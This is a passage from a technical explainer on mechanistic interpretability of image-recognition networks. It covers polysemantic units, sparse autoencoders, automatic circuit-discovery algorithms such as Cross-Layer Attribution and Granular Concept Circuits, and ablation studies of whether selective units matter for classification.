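poodle = max(0, A − B/2 − C/2)

The car photograph gives car = 0.8 and poodle = 0, and the poodle photograph gives car = 0 and poodle = 1. But if a poodle and a terrier appear at the same position, A and B are both 1, and the later layer computes car = 1 even though there is no car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It can also save many units, because a layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

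Units that respond to several features make circuit diagrams ambiguous. Suppose a unit that responds to five features connects to another unit that responds to five. Any of the first unit's features can activate it, and the signal it sends can count towards any of the second unit's features. That makes 25 possible links, such as "whiskers are evidence for a cat" or "whiskers are evidence for a lorry". The network has a single grid of weights for all 25, so a researcher can't inspect them separately. Adding a third such unit to the chain makes 125 possible combinations.

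### Separating the routes into one unit

A unit that responds to both dogs and metal cylinders may be detecting something they share that people don't notice. Or the network may detect dogs and cylinders separately and send both signals to the same unit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) offers a way to tell these possibilities apart.

The method gives a score to each grid of weights that leads, directly or indirectly, to the chosen unit:

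score = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here a is what the grid contributes at one position, and f is the activation of the chosen unit. The derivative is the rate at which f changes with a, so the product estimates how much f would change if the contribution were removed. The researchers keep the grids with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without retraining. For one unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, 13 of 12,864 grids were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the original ones. This small circuit responded mostly to a magenta dot, although the image generated for the unit had looked complicated.

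The routes can be separated because the scores depend on the photographs used to compute them. Unit 9 of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds most to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers computed separate scores from the terriers and the cylinders, and pruned the network once with each set. If the unit detected a property shared by terriers and cylinders, a circuit that preserved its response to terriers would also preserve its response to cylinders.

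As the researchers removed more grids, the terrier circuit stopped responding to cylinders well before it stopped responding to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. They measured overlap by dividing the number of grids the circuits shared by the total number of distinct grids across the two. The circuits used much the same grids in the first layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, but diverged in later layers.

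To test whether any two sets of images would produce different circuits, the researchers pooled the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves, and pruned once for each half. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each preserved the unit's response to the other half. The separation between the original circuits must therefore come from the difference between terriers and cylinders. The result was similar for a unit that responds to monkey faces and written text.

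But a unit can have separate routes without having unrelated meanings. The same article splits a detector for concentric circles into circuits for arcs at different angles, and these circuits share fewer than a tenth of their grids. Few people would call that unit polysemantic. InceptionV1's dog-head unit, with its left-facing and right-facing pathways, might split in the same way. Pruning shows that a unit computes its responses in different ways, but people still have to judge whether the things it responds to are related.

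The example also comes from a version of AlexNet whose training pushed many of its weights towards zero, which may have made the routes easier to separate.

Later work turns separate routes into separate units. *PURE* (2024) divides a unit's responses according to the circuit that produced them, but leaves the network as it was. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the network itself. One of their examples is unit 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. Let s₁ be the input that matters mainly for clocks, s₂ the input that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and s₀ everything else. The team built three new units that compute s₁ + s₀, s₂ + s₀ and s₀. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

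(s₁ + s₀) + (s₂ + s₀) − s₀ = s₁ + s₂ + s₀

This is the original input, so the network's output doesn't change. On average, across all the units the team split this way, each new unit kept roughly the original response to its own class (114% and 125%) and had a small negative response to the other class (−9% and −21%).

Hesse and colleagues decided which units to split by comparing the earlier units that contribute to each of a unit's responses. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same contributors in the same proportions, and called a unit polysemantic if it scored below 0.5. The unit that responds to clocks and cauliflower scored 0.47, so they would not have split it with a threshold of 0.45.

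Neither kind of splitting shows whether the network's predictions depend on a given route. Hamblin and colleagues measured how well their circuits preserve one unit's activation, but did not measure the predictions, so later layers could respond to the terrier signal, the cylinder signal, both or neither. Hesse and colleagues selected units by their estimated contribution to the class scores, but they preserved the output by design, so their result can't show what would happen if one of the two meanings were removed.

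### Replacing units with learned features

Splitting one unit at a time doesn't help when a feature is spread over many units, as cars are in mixed4d. A sparse autoencoder looks for such features across a whole layer at once. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, each a fixed combination of units, and rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

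Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, d_i is a direction in the dictionary, and f_i is the strength of that feature. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term is the error in the reconstruction x̂. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. In the example with three dog units, the car's activations were (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The autoencoder could represent them as 0.6 poodle, 0.6 terrier and 0.6 husky, for a total strength of 1.8. It could also learn a single direction that points equally along all three units. If each direction has length 1, that feature's strength is only about 1.04, so the penalty favours a separate feature for cars.

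Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as there were units. The curve detectors were a good test case because researchers already knew a lot about them, including the gaps between the directions they cover. Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves in the missing directions. Gorton confirmed these responses using drawn curves of many angles and sizes.

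Unit 359 of mixed3b is one of the units that respond to curves in two directions. Gorton's autoencoder split it into one feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The third feature became weaker and the single-direction features became stronger. This fits superposition, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

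Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey. The original autoencoders also covered only one of the parallel filter sizes in mixed3a and mixed3b. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across filter sizes, so the original autoencoders must have missed some of them.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moves on to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where the dog-head and car circuits are. Its autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the others to zero, instead of using a penalty. This helps to avoid dictionary entries that never become active.

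In mixed4b, Bozoukov found a feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right. Both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced through individual units, which is encouraging because Bozoukov used a different method. But the paper doesn't show that the left-facing and right-facing features inhibit each other, which was the most distinctive part of the original circuit.

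People still have to work out what an autoencoder's directions mean, so labels are a problem here too. Bozoukov calls the mixed4c feature a detector for animal faces in one passage and a detector for animals near the bottom of the image in another. Both descriptions may fit the photographs, but they lead to different explanations of the circuit.

### Are learned features easier to label?

The best direct comparison of units and learned features comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated visualisations without knowing whether each came from a unit or a learned feature. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features more interpretable than the units in every layer. The researchers then labelled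 about 6,600 features by hand and found curve detectors that together covered all directions, much like those in InceptionV1.

A feature that looks interpretable may still have the wrong label. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, similar to the one Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. One AI model describes each image patch in words. A language model then reads these descriptions alongside a feature's activations, proposes a label, and uses that label to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect label would give 1.

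Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and image collection, the average score was never above 0.44. The autoencoders still accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that people can describe. The common measures of interpretability also mostly didn't agree with one another, so the same autoencoder could look good or bad depending on which measure a researcher chose.

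The test may have caused some of the low scores, because written descriptions lose visual detail and a poor description can make the prediction worse even when the feature is clear. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their scores with people's performance and found a correlation of 0.62, but this came from only 14 images and two features, and the plausible range for the correlation was 0.13 to 0.87.

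Even the place where a feature is most active can suggest the wrong label. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature for despair that was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but they traced the activation mainly to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. To test such tracing, they added patches one by one to a blank image. Patches chosen by tracing restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature was most active. In one late layer, about 14% of the features they inspected were most active away from the patches that caused the activation. The problem should be milder in the early layers of a convolutional network, where a unit receives input only from a small region around its position.

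### From features to a replacement model

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so its training doesn't indicate which features the network uses to classify an object, unless researchers train it on contributions to the class scores instead. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of top-activating images may not show that a feature influences the model's behaviour. The reconstruction is also only approximate, as Hesse and colleagues point out, and what it leaves out could affect the prediction.

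Researchers use a replacement model to try to connect the features to the output. The model replaces the activations in every layer with learned features and keeps the reconstruction error as an extra term. Researchers then estimate how much each feature affects the class score through the features that follow it. To find the circuit for a photograph, they work backwards from the output and select the most important features in each layer.

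*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested such circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over circuits of different sizes. When the researchers replaced every feature outside the circuit with its typical value, a standard vision transformer kept 94% of its score for the correct class. It kept 61% with circuits made of ordinary units and 30% with randomly chosen features. This is evidence that the selected features carry much of the information behind the class score, which can't be established from their labels or the quality of the reconstruction.

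The reverse test is less informative because almost any circuit in this model would look necessary. Replacing the circuit's own features with typical values removed 99.6% of the score, but replacing randomly chosen features the same way also removed 78%.

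## How are circuits found automatically?

Olah and colleagues traced the car circuit by hand, by generating images for individual units and looking up the three units with the largest weights to the car detector. This is slow. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs of units between mixed4b and mixed4c, so a researcher who spent one minute on each pair would need more than two years of full-time work. Adding a unit from mixed4d to each pair gives about 138 million chains of three units.

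A computer can test connections much faster, but it can't test every combination, because 512 units have 2⁵¹² subsets. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm developed for language models, tests one connection at a time. It replaces the signal on the connection with the signal from an altered input, and deletes the connection if the output barely gets worse. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) says that even this takes a lot of computation for larger models, because each test means running the network again.

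Automatic methods therefore need to estimate, with little computation, how strongly one unit influences another. One algorithm for image-recognition networks uses gradients, while another switches off single units and recomputes only the next layer.

### Cross-Layer Attribution

The gradient-based algorithm is Cross-Layer Attribution, by Rajaram and colleagues. The user supplies photographs of a concept, a series of layers, and the number k of units to keep in each layer. For each photograph, the algorithm scores every pair of units in adjacent layers:

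score(m → n) = |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

Here a_m is the activation of the earlier unit, and ‖a_n‖ is the size of the later unit's response, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared activations over all positions. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which that size changes as a_m rises. The algorithm then averages each score over the photographs.

Suppose one unit has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, and another has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.05. The first scores 2 (4 × 0.5) and the second 0.5 (10 × 0.05), so the algorithm ranks the first higher even though it is less active. The more active unit might respond to tarmac, which is common in photographs of cars but makes little difference to the later unit. Rajaram and colleagues found that their circuits differed a lot from the sets of most active units in each layer, so highly active units with little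 effect seem to be common.

Because the algorithm computes each gradient on a particular photograph, it also takes account of the ReLUs that the 2020 diagrams left out.

Once it has the average scores, the algorithm chooses the units:

1. In the first layer, it takes the k units with the highest total score to the whole of the next layer.
2. In each later layer, it takes the k units with the highest total score from the units it has just chosen in the layer before.
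3. It then works backwards from the second-last layer to the first. In each layer it chooses again, this time by the total score to the chosen units in the layer after.
4. It works forwards again, as in step 2.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a full round changes nothing.

Here is an example with k = 1 and invented scores:

| Earlier unit | Scores to the next layer |
|---|---|
| A (first layer) | 4 to P, 3 to Q |
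| B (first layer) | 1 to P, 5 to Q |
| P (second layer) | 2 to X, 1 to Y |
| Q (second layer) | 4 to X, 1 to Y |

Unit A has a higher total than B (7 versus 6), so the algorithm starts with A, then takes P and X. It then works backwards from X and replaces P with Q, because 4 is greater than 2. Next, it works backwards from Q and replaces A with B, because 5 is greater than 3. Further sweeps change nothing, so the circuit is B, Q and X.

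The sweeps correct a poor first guess here, but they can also stop at a weaker pair. Suppose A scores 4 to P and 2 to another unit R, B scores 5 to Q, and all other scores are 0. The algorithm starts with A, which has the highest total (6), then picks P and stops without finding the stronger pair, B and Q.

### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues checked their algorithm against the hand-traced car circuit. They gave it 100 ImageNet photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and set k to 5 for layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d of InceptionV1. The algorithm found all four units of the original circuit: 237, 373 and 491 in mixed4b, and 447 in mixed4c. It also selected eleven units that were not in Olah and colleagues' diagram, and Rajaram and colleagues report that all of these are selective for car features too.

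Luck can't explain the match, because five units drawn at random from mixed4b would include all three known ones only about once in 2.2 million draws. But some agreement was likely, since the gradient between neighbouring layers comes largely from the same weights that Olah and colleagues inspected. So the match is better evidence that the algorithm works than that the car circuit is real.

The algorithm did not need to be given unit 447 in advance, though, and it found more units than the hand search had. The extra units suggest that the three-input diagram showed only part of what these layers compute about cars. Five of the extra units are in mixed4d, where Olah and colleagues had found the car feature spread over units that mainly respond to dogs. Both findings can be right, since a layer may have some units devoted to cars and others that respond to both cars and dogs.

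The result could still depend on the choice of k. To check this, Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt circuits from scratch at many sizes and compared each with the next size up. The overlap never fell below 0.85. If a circuit with 55 units per layer contained all of a circuit with 50, their overlap would be 50/55, or 0.91. An overlap of 0.85 would mean they share about 48 units per layer. Raising k slightly therefore adds units and keeps most of the old ones, although small changes could add up between k = 10 and k = 100.

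The team also looked for signs that circuits for single objects combine into larger ones. They made a dataset called CatFish, in which each picture shows two ImageNet objects on a plain background and has one label for the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They retrained InceptionV1 on these pictures and found a circuit for each pair and one for each object. Each pair's circuit overlapped heavily with the combined circuits of its two objects.

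Rajaram and colleagues take this to suggest that the object circuits directly compose the pair circuit, but the overlap alone is weak evidence for that. A picture containing a tabby will activate tabby units, which can score highly whether or not any later unit combines them with pyjama units.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Cross-Layer Attribution returns one circuit for each set of photographs, but even a single photograph usually shows several things. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds several circuits for one photograph, each growing from a different starting unit. A unit qualifies as a starting unit if its activation on the photograph is in the top 1% of its activations across the dataset. This test compares each unit only with itself, so it doesn't favor units that always output large numbers.

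The algorithm sets the starting unit c to zero and recomputes the next layer. Let a be the original activations of the layer containing c, and â the same activations with c zeroed. If f_n gives the activation of unit n in the next layer, then

drop(c → n) = max(0, f_n(a) − f_n(â))

S_NS(c → n) = drop(c → n) / Σ_j drop(c → j)

S_NS, the Neuron Sensitivity Score, is unit n's share of the total drop. One recomputation gives the scores for all the units in the next layer, so going from mixed4b to mixed4c would take 512 recomputations per photograph instead of 262,144.

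The other score, the Semantic Flow Score, compares the photographs that activate the two units most:

S_SF(c → n) = |T_c ∩ T_n| / |T_c|

T_c is the set of photographs that activate unit c most strongly, and T_n is the corresponding set for unit n. If each set has ten photographs and five are in both, the score is 0.5.

The algorithm keeps a link only if both scores are high enough. It sets the threshold for S_NS with the peak-over-threshold method, which fits a curve to the scores above a high percentile to decide which are exceptionally large. The appendix to *Granular Concept Circuits* recommends a percentile between 90 and 95. The threshold for S_SF is the average score over all units in the later layer.

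This example uses invented numbers, with ten top photographs per unit:

| Later unit | Activation before and after zeroing c | Drop | S_NS | Shared photographs | S_SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, then 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 5, then 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 4, then 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| S | 1, then 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the threshold for S_NS is 0.3, P and Q pass the first test. The average S_SF is 0.2, so Q fails the second test and only P is added to the circuit. The algorithm then zeroes P to look for links to the following layer, and continues until no link passes both tests. It repeats the procedure for each starting unit.

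#### Why add a correlational score?

S_NS comes from an intervention, so it is evidence that one unit influences another. S_SF is only a correlation, since two units can share their top photographs without either affecting the other.

Kwon and colleagues add S_SF because a unit can strongly affect another that responds to something apparently unrelated. They call such connections spurious and warn that these could misrepresent how the units are related. But in the example, Q does fall from 5 to 3 when the algorithm zeroes c. Leaving out that link makes the circuit easier to interpret but a less complete account of what the network computes.

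The filter may also remove the links that matter most for explaining how a network builds object detectors. For example, a window unit might respond most to photographs of buses and house fronts, and so share few top photographs with a car unit. The algorithm could then drop the link between them, even if windows are important evidence for a car. It is more likely to keep links between units that detect much the same thing.

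The published circuits are consistent with this. One circuit for a peacock in ResNet-50 goes from blue tones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. Another includes unit 861 in four successive blocks of layers. ResNet-50 adds each block's input to its output, so much of a unit's activation carries over to the unit with the same number in the next block. A link from unit 861 to unit 861 therefore probably shows the network passing a feature along rather than building a new one.

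#### What the algorithm finds, and what people think of it

Given a photograph of a scoreboard, the algorithm found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Given a photograph of a window screen, it found 11. It can also look for circuits that several photographs share. From pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, it found a circuit for wheels, and from pictures of a daisy and a peacock, it found one for a radiating pattern. Kwon and colleagues also applied it to other convolutional networks and to vision transformers.

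They then asked 33 people to judge the circuits:

| What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a circuit was relevant to the photograph | 3.65 out of 5 |
| Whether the circuits covered the photograph's various concepts | 4.0 out of 5 |
| Whether a circuit represented several photographs together | 4.45 out of 5 |
| Whether the connections were appropriate | more than 90% agreed |
| Whether the circuits were more meaningful and diverse than those from Visual Concept Connectome, an earlier method | 70% agreed |

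Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance got the lowest score because some circuits represent the background instead of the main object.

The way the algorithm selects connections makes high approval for them more likely. It keeps only links between units with an above-average share of top photographs in common, and people see example photographs for each unit when they judge a link, so connected units tend to look related. Kwon and colleagues report no ratings for links chosen by S_SF alone, which would show whether people can tell real influence from resemblance. The study is good evidence that people find the circuits easy to interpret, but it can't show that the network works as the circuits suggest.

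### What the two algorithms miss

Rajaram and colleagues name the fixed number of units per layer as the main limitation of Cross-Layer Attribution. With k = 5, the circuit would include three irrelevant units from a layer where only two matter for cars, and would leave out seven relevant units from a layer where twelve matter. Anani and colleagues list a similar limitation for their 2026 method, which takes the same fraction of units from every layer.

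Granular Concept Circuits lets the number of units vary, but its scores don't show how large an effect is. If zeroing a unit lowers two later units by 3 and 2, their scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If it lowers them by 0.003 and 0.002, the scores are the same, because the algorithm divides each drop by the total. A unit with hardly any influence can therefore appear to have strong links.

The circuits that both algorithms find also depend on which photographs are used. Cross-Layer Attribution averages over its examples, so a unit that scores 10 on one car in ten and 0 on the rest averages 1 and ranks below a unit that scores 1.5 on every car. The first unit might detect an open roof, which matters a great deal for a few cars. In vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits built from different samples of the same class had an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8. Granular Concept Circuits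 can start from a single photograph, which makes rare features easier to find, but the circuit may apply only to that photograph.

Both algorithms add whole units to a circuit, so links through polysemantic units also remain ambiguous. Bozoukov describes a method that links features from sparse autoencoders instead of whole units. The method removes the direction that corresponds to one feature, finds what changes most in the next layer, and matches that change to the most similar feature there.

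#### Testing one unit at a time

Both scores measure the effect of each earlier unit separately, so they fail when two units can substitute for each other. Suppose a later unit computes min(1, a + b), so that either input alone is enough for a full response, and a photograph gives a = 1 and b = 1. Zeroing a leaves the output at 1, because b is still active. A small change in a also has no effect, so its gradient is 0. The same holds for b. Both algorithms therefore give both units a score of 0, although removing the pair would take the output from 1 to 0.

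Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing all combinations would capture more, but there are too many to test in practice. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on language models, warns of the same problem with gradients, namely that a fully activated unit can have a gradient near zero and still be critical.

A common remedy is to average the gradient along a path. If a and b rise together steadily from 0 to 1, raising a increases the output at a rate of 1 for the first half of the path. The rate is then 0, because the output is already at its maximum. The average gradient is 0.5, so each unit gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the whole change in the output.

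#### Losing the inhibition

Both algorithms would also miss the inhibition in the toy dog-head circuit, where the later left-facing unit computes max(0, L − R). With L = 1 and R = 0.4, as before, it outputs 0.6.

In Cross-Layer Attribution, L scores 1 × 1 = 1 and R scores 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4. The algorithm keeps the units with the highest totals, so an inhibitory unit like R ranks last. In Granular Concept Circuits, zeroing R raises the later unit from 0.6 to 1. The formula replaces the difference, −0.4, with 0 because Kwon and colleagues wanted to keep only positive relationships.

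Either algorithm could therefore find the left-facing pathway and leave out the inhibition from the right-facing one. The result would look like a circuit that only adds up evidence for a dog facing left, the simpler explanation that Olah and colleagues rejected.

### Newer methods

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, keep the inhibition by scoring whole paths from the input to the output. They start from a baseline input, usually all zeros, and move it gradually towards the real one. At each step they multiply the gradients along every connection in a path, and then they add up the results over all the steps:

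C(path) = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) · … · (∂A₁/∂A₀) · (∂A₀/∂α) dα

A₀ is the input at the start of the path, A₁ to A_L are the units along it, and A_L is the output. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The contributions of all the paths sum exactly to the change in the output.

If we treat L and R as the inputs of the toy dog circuit and the final head unit as the output, the path from L through the left-facing unit contributes +1, and the path from R through the same unit contributes −0.4. The two paths through the right-facing unit contribute 0 because that unit stays off. The contributions sum to 0.6, the head unit's activation, and the inhibition from R appears as a separate contribution.

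The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and one of the networks that Liu and colleagues searched has about 10²⁸ of them. To avoid calculating them all, their algorithm builds paths one unit at a time. For each partial path, it calculates a limit, which is the largest contribution that any continuation could make, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. When a finished path's contribution exceeds the limit for every unfinished path, it is certain to be the strongest one left.

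In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one unit was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because the paths through it made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled out. An importance score for the whole unit would therefore make it look unimportant. Adding up the contributions of the paths through a unit gives the kind of measure used in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which studies hidden units by their contributions to the output instead of their activations.

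Liu and colleagues mention InceptionV1's car detector as an example of excitation and inhibition working together, but their experiments use other networks. The convolutional one predicts the activity of cells in a mouse's retina and has only two hidden layers of 16 units each, with 256 paths between units. In that network, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer units as the strongest excitatory ones. Repeating this analysis on the dog-head circuit would be valuable because the paths' contributions would show how much the mutual inhibition matters on real photographs.

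In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) first train a small network to hide as much of an image as possible while keeping the classifier's label the same and its activations similar. For a photograph of an EntleBucher, a Swiss dog breed, about 5% of the pixels were enough for a ResNet-18 to give the same label, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They then run the classifier on the remaining pixels, keep the most active units in each layer, and score each connection by the total size of its weights times the activation of the earlier unit.

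Hiding the background should remove some of the units that respond to grass or tarmac. But the connection score ignores a weight's sign, so in the toy dog circuit the inhibitory connection from R would score 0.4, the same as an excitatory connection of equal strength. Suhail and colleagues also use gradients to highlight units and connections that affect the class score. The 5% result shows that a few pixels are enough to produce the label, but not whether the selected units are enough.

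Hadad and colleagues take the opposite approach and start with the whole network. Their basic algorithm removes filters one at a time and puts each one back if the remaining circuit no longer matches the full network closely enough. To check the match, they use software that proves the circuit's class scores stay close to the full network's for every image within a small distance of the original images, whereas a common check compares the scores on a sample of images. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and calculate how far apart the two sets of scores can get.

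They compared the two kinds of check on networks for small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet):

| Images | Average filters kept, sampled / proved | Average time, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s | 27.6% |
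| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s | 9.5% |

More than half of the sampled circuits matched the network on the test images but could fail after tiny changes to those images. All the circuits found with the proof passed, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The proof took up to 50 minutes per circuit even on these small networks, and Hadad and colleagues say current verification software is limited for state-of-the-art models.

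A proof also doesn't stop the search from getting stuck on a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the six-component toy network, v₁ alone is enough, but removing components one at a time, in any order, eliminates only v₆. Components v₂ to v₅ cancel in pairs, so removing just one of a pair changes the output and the algorithm puts it back, which leaves five components. Hadad and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm doesn't get stuck this way if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The toy network doesn't meet that condition, because adding v₂ to v₁ changes the output.

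## Does a unit that responds to an object help to recognise it?

Suppose two units, A and B, both output 1 on every photograph of a dog and 0 on every other photograph. A later layer computes the dog score as

dog = 2A + 0B

Units A and B both correlate perfectly with the score, which is 2 on dogs and 0 on everything else. Their activations are enough to call both of them dog detectors. But zeroing A lowers the score on a dog photograph from 2 to 0, while zeroing B leaves it at 2.

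Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between information that a system represents and information that its later computations use. Neuroscientists faced this problem first. They can tell the category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The same problem led to an open dispute among vision network researchers in 2018, when two teams removed units from trained classifiers and seemed to get opposite answers.

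### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on tabby cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 1 if the unit is active on only one class and 0 if it is equally active on all of them.

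The team then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage would be 1 if removing a more selective unit always did more damage. It was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. That negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than the others.

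Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference. The paper it summarised warned that studying highly selective units, or generating images to excite them, "may be misleading". This challenged the line of work that led to the circuits in InceptionV1.

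Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about which class an image belongs to. They tried this measure because a unit can carry a little information about many classes and still get a low selectivity score.

But selectivity for a class is different from selectivity for a feature, such as a curve, a snout or a car window. A perfect fur detector might output 1 on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 on the rest. Its μ_max would be 1 and its μ_rest would be 399/999, or about 0.4, so its selectivity would be only 0.43. That score is unremarkable, even though the unit detects fur perfectly and a dog circuit might depend on it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured feature selectivity and could not say whether their results would extend to it.

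### Damage to particular classes

The other limitation was the use of overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) removed units in much the same way but recorded accuracy separately for each class. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or the 365 scene classes of Places.

A unit can be very important for recognising one kind of scene and still have little effect on overall accuracy. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 equally large classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

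Removing units that respond to other objects had similar effects. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most on classes of objects that have wheels as an important part. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although none lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

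Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal damaged overall accuracy. But removing more selective units did more damage to the class that was worst affected. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, since selectivity can be a fairly good guide to how much a unit matters to some class even though it is a poor guide to how much the unit matters on average.

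The loss in the worst-hit class tends to overstate a unit's effect, because the largest of 365 changes will often be sizeable by chance. To check for this, the team removed random mixtures of units instead of single units. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new axis combined many units, set one axis to zero and rotated the activations back. The worst-hit classes lost less than when the team removed single units, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

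A unit's responses also help predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and used it to predict this class for units in two other copies. It was wrong for most units, but its accuracy of about 38% was far above the roughly 0.3% expected from guessing among 365 classes.

Groups of units matter more than single ones. For each class, the team removed units one after another, always choosing the unit whose removal would lower that class's score most. Removing five units lowered a class's score by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

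#### Ski resorts

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), used a larger network, VGG-16, and a stricter procedure. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognising a class in the training photographs. They then removed the top units and measured the effect on different photographs, so that a quirk in the test set could not make a unit look important.

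The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, and it gives the two groups equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
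| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The results were similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered the original score by 3.6 points.

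This is strong evidence that a scene class depends on a few units in this layer. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance before looking at what they respond to, so finding that the important units detect snow and mountains doesn't show that every snow detector is important. They did find that units important to many classes matched recognisable concepts better than units important to one class or none.

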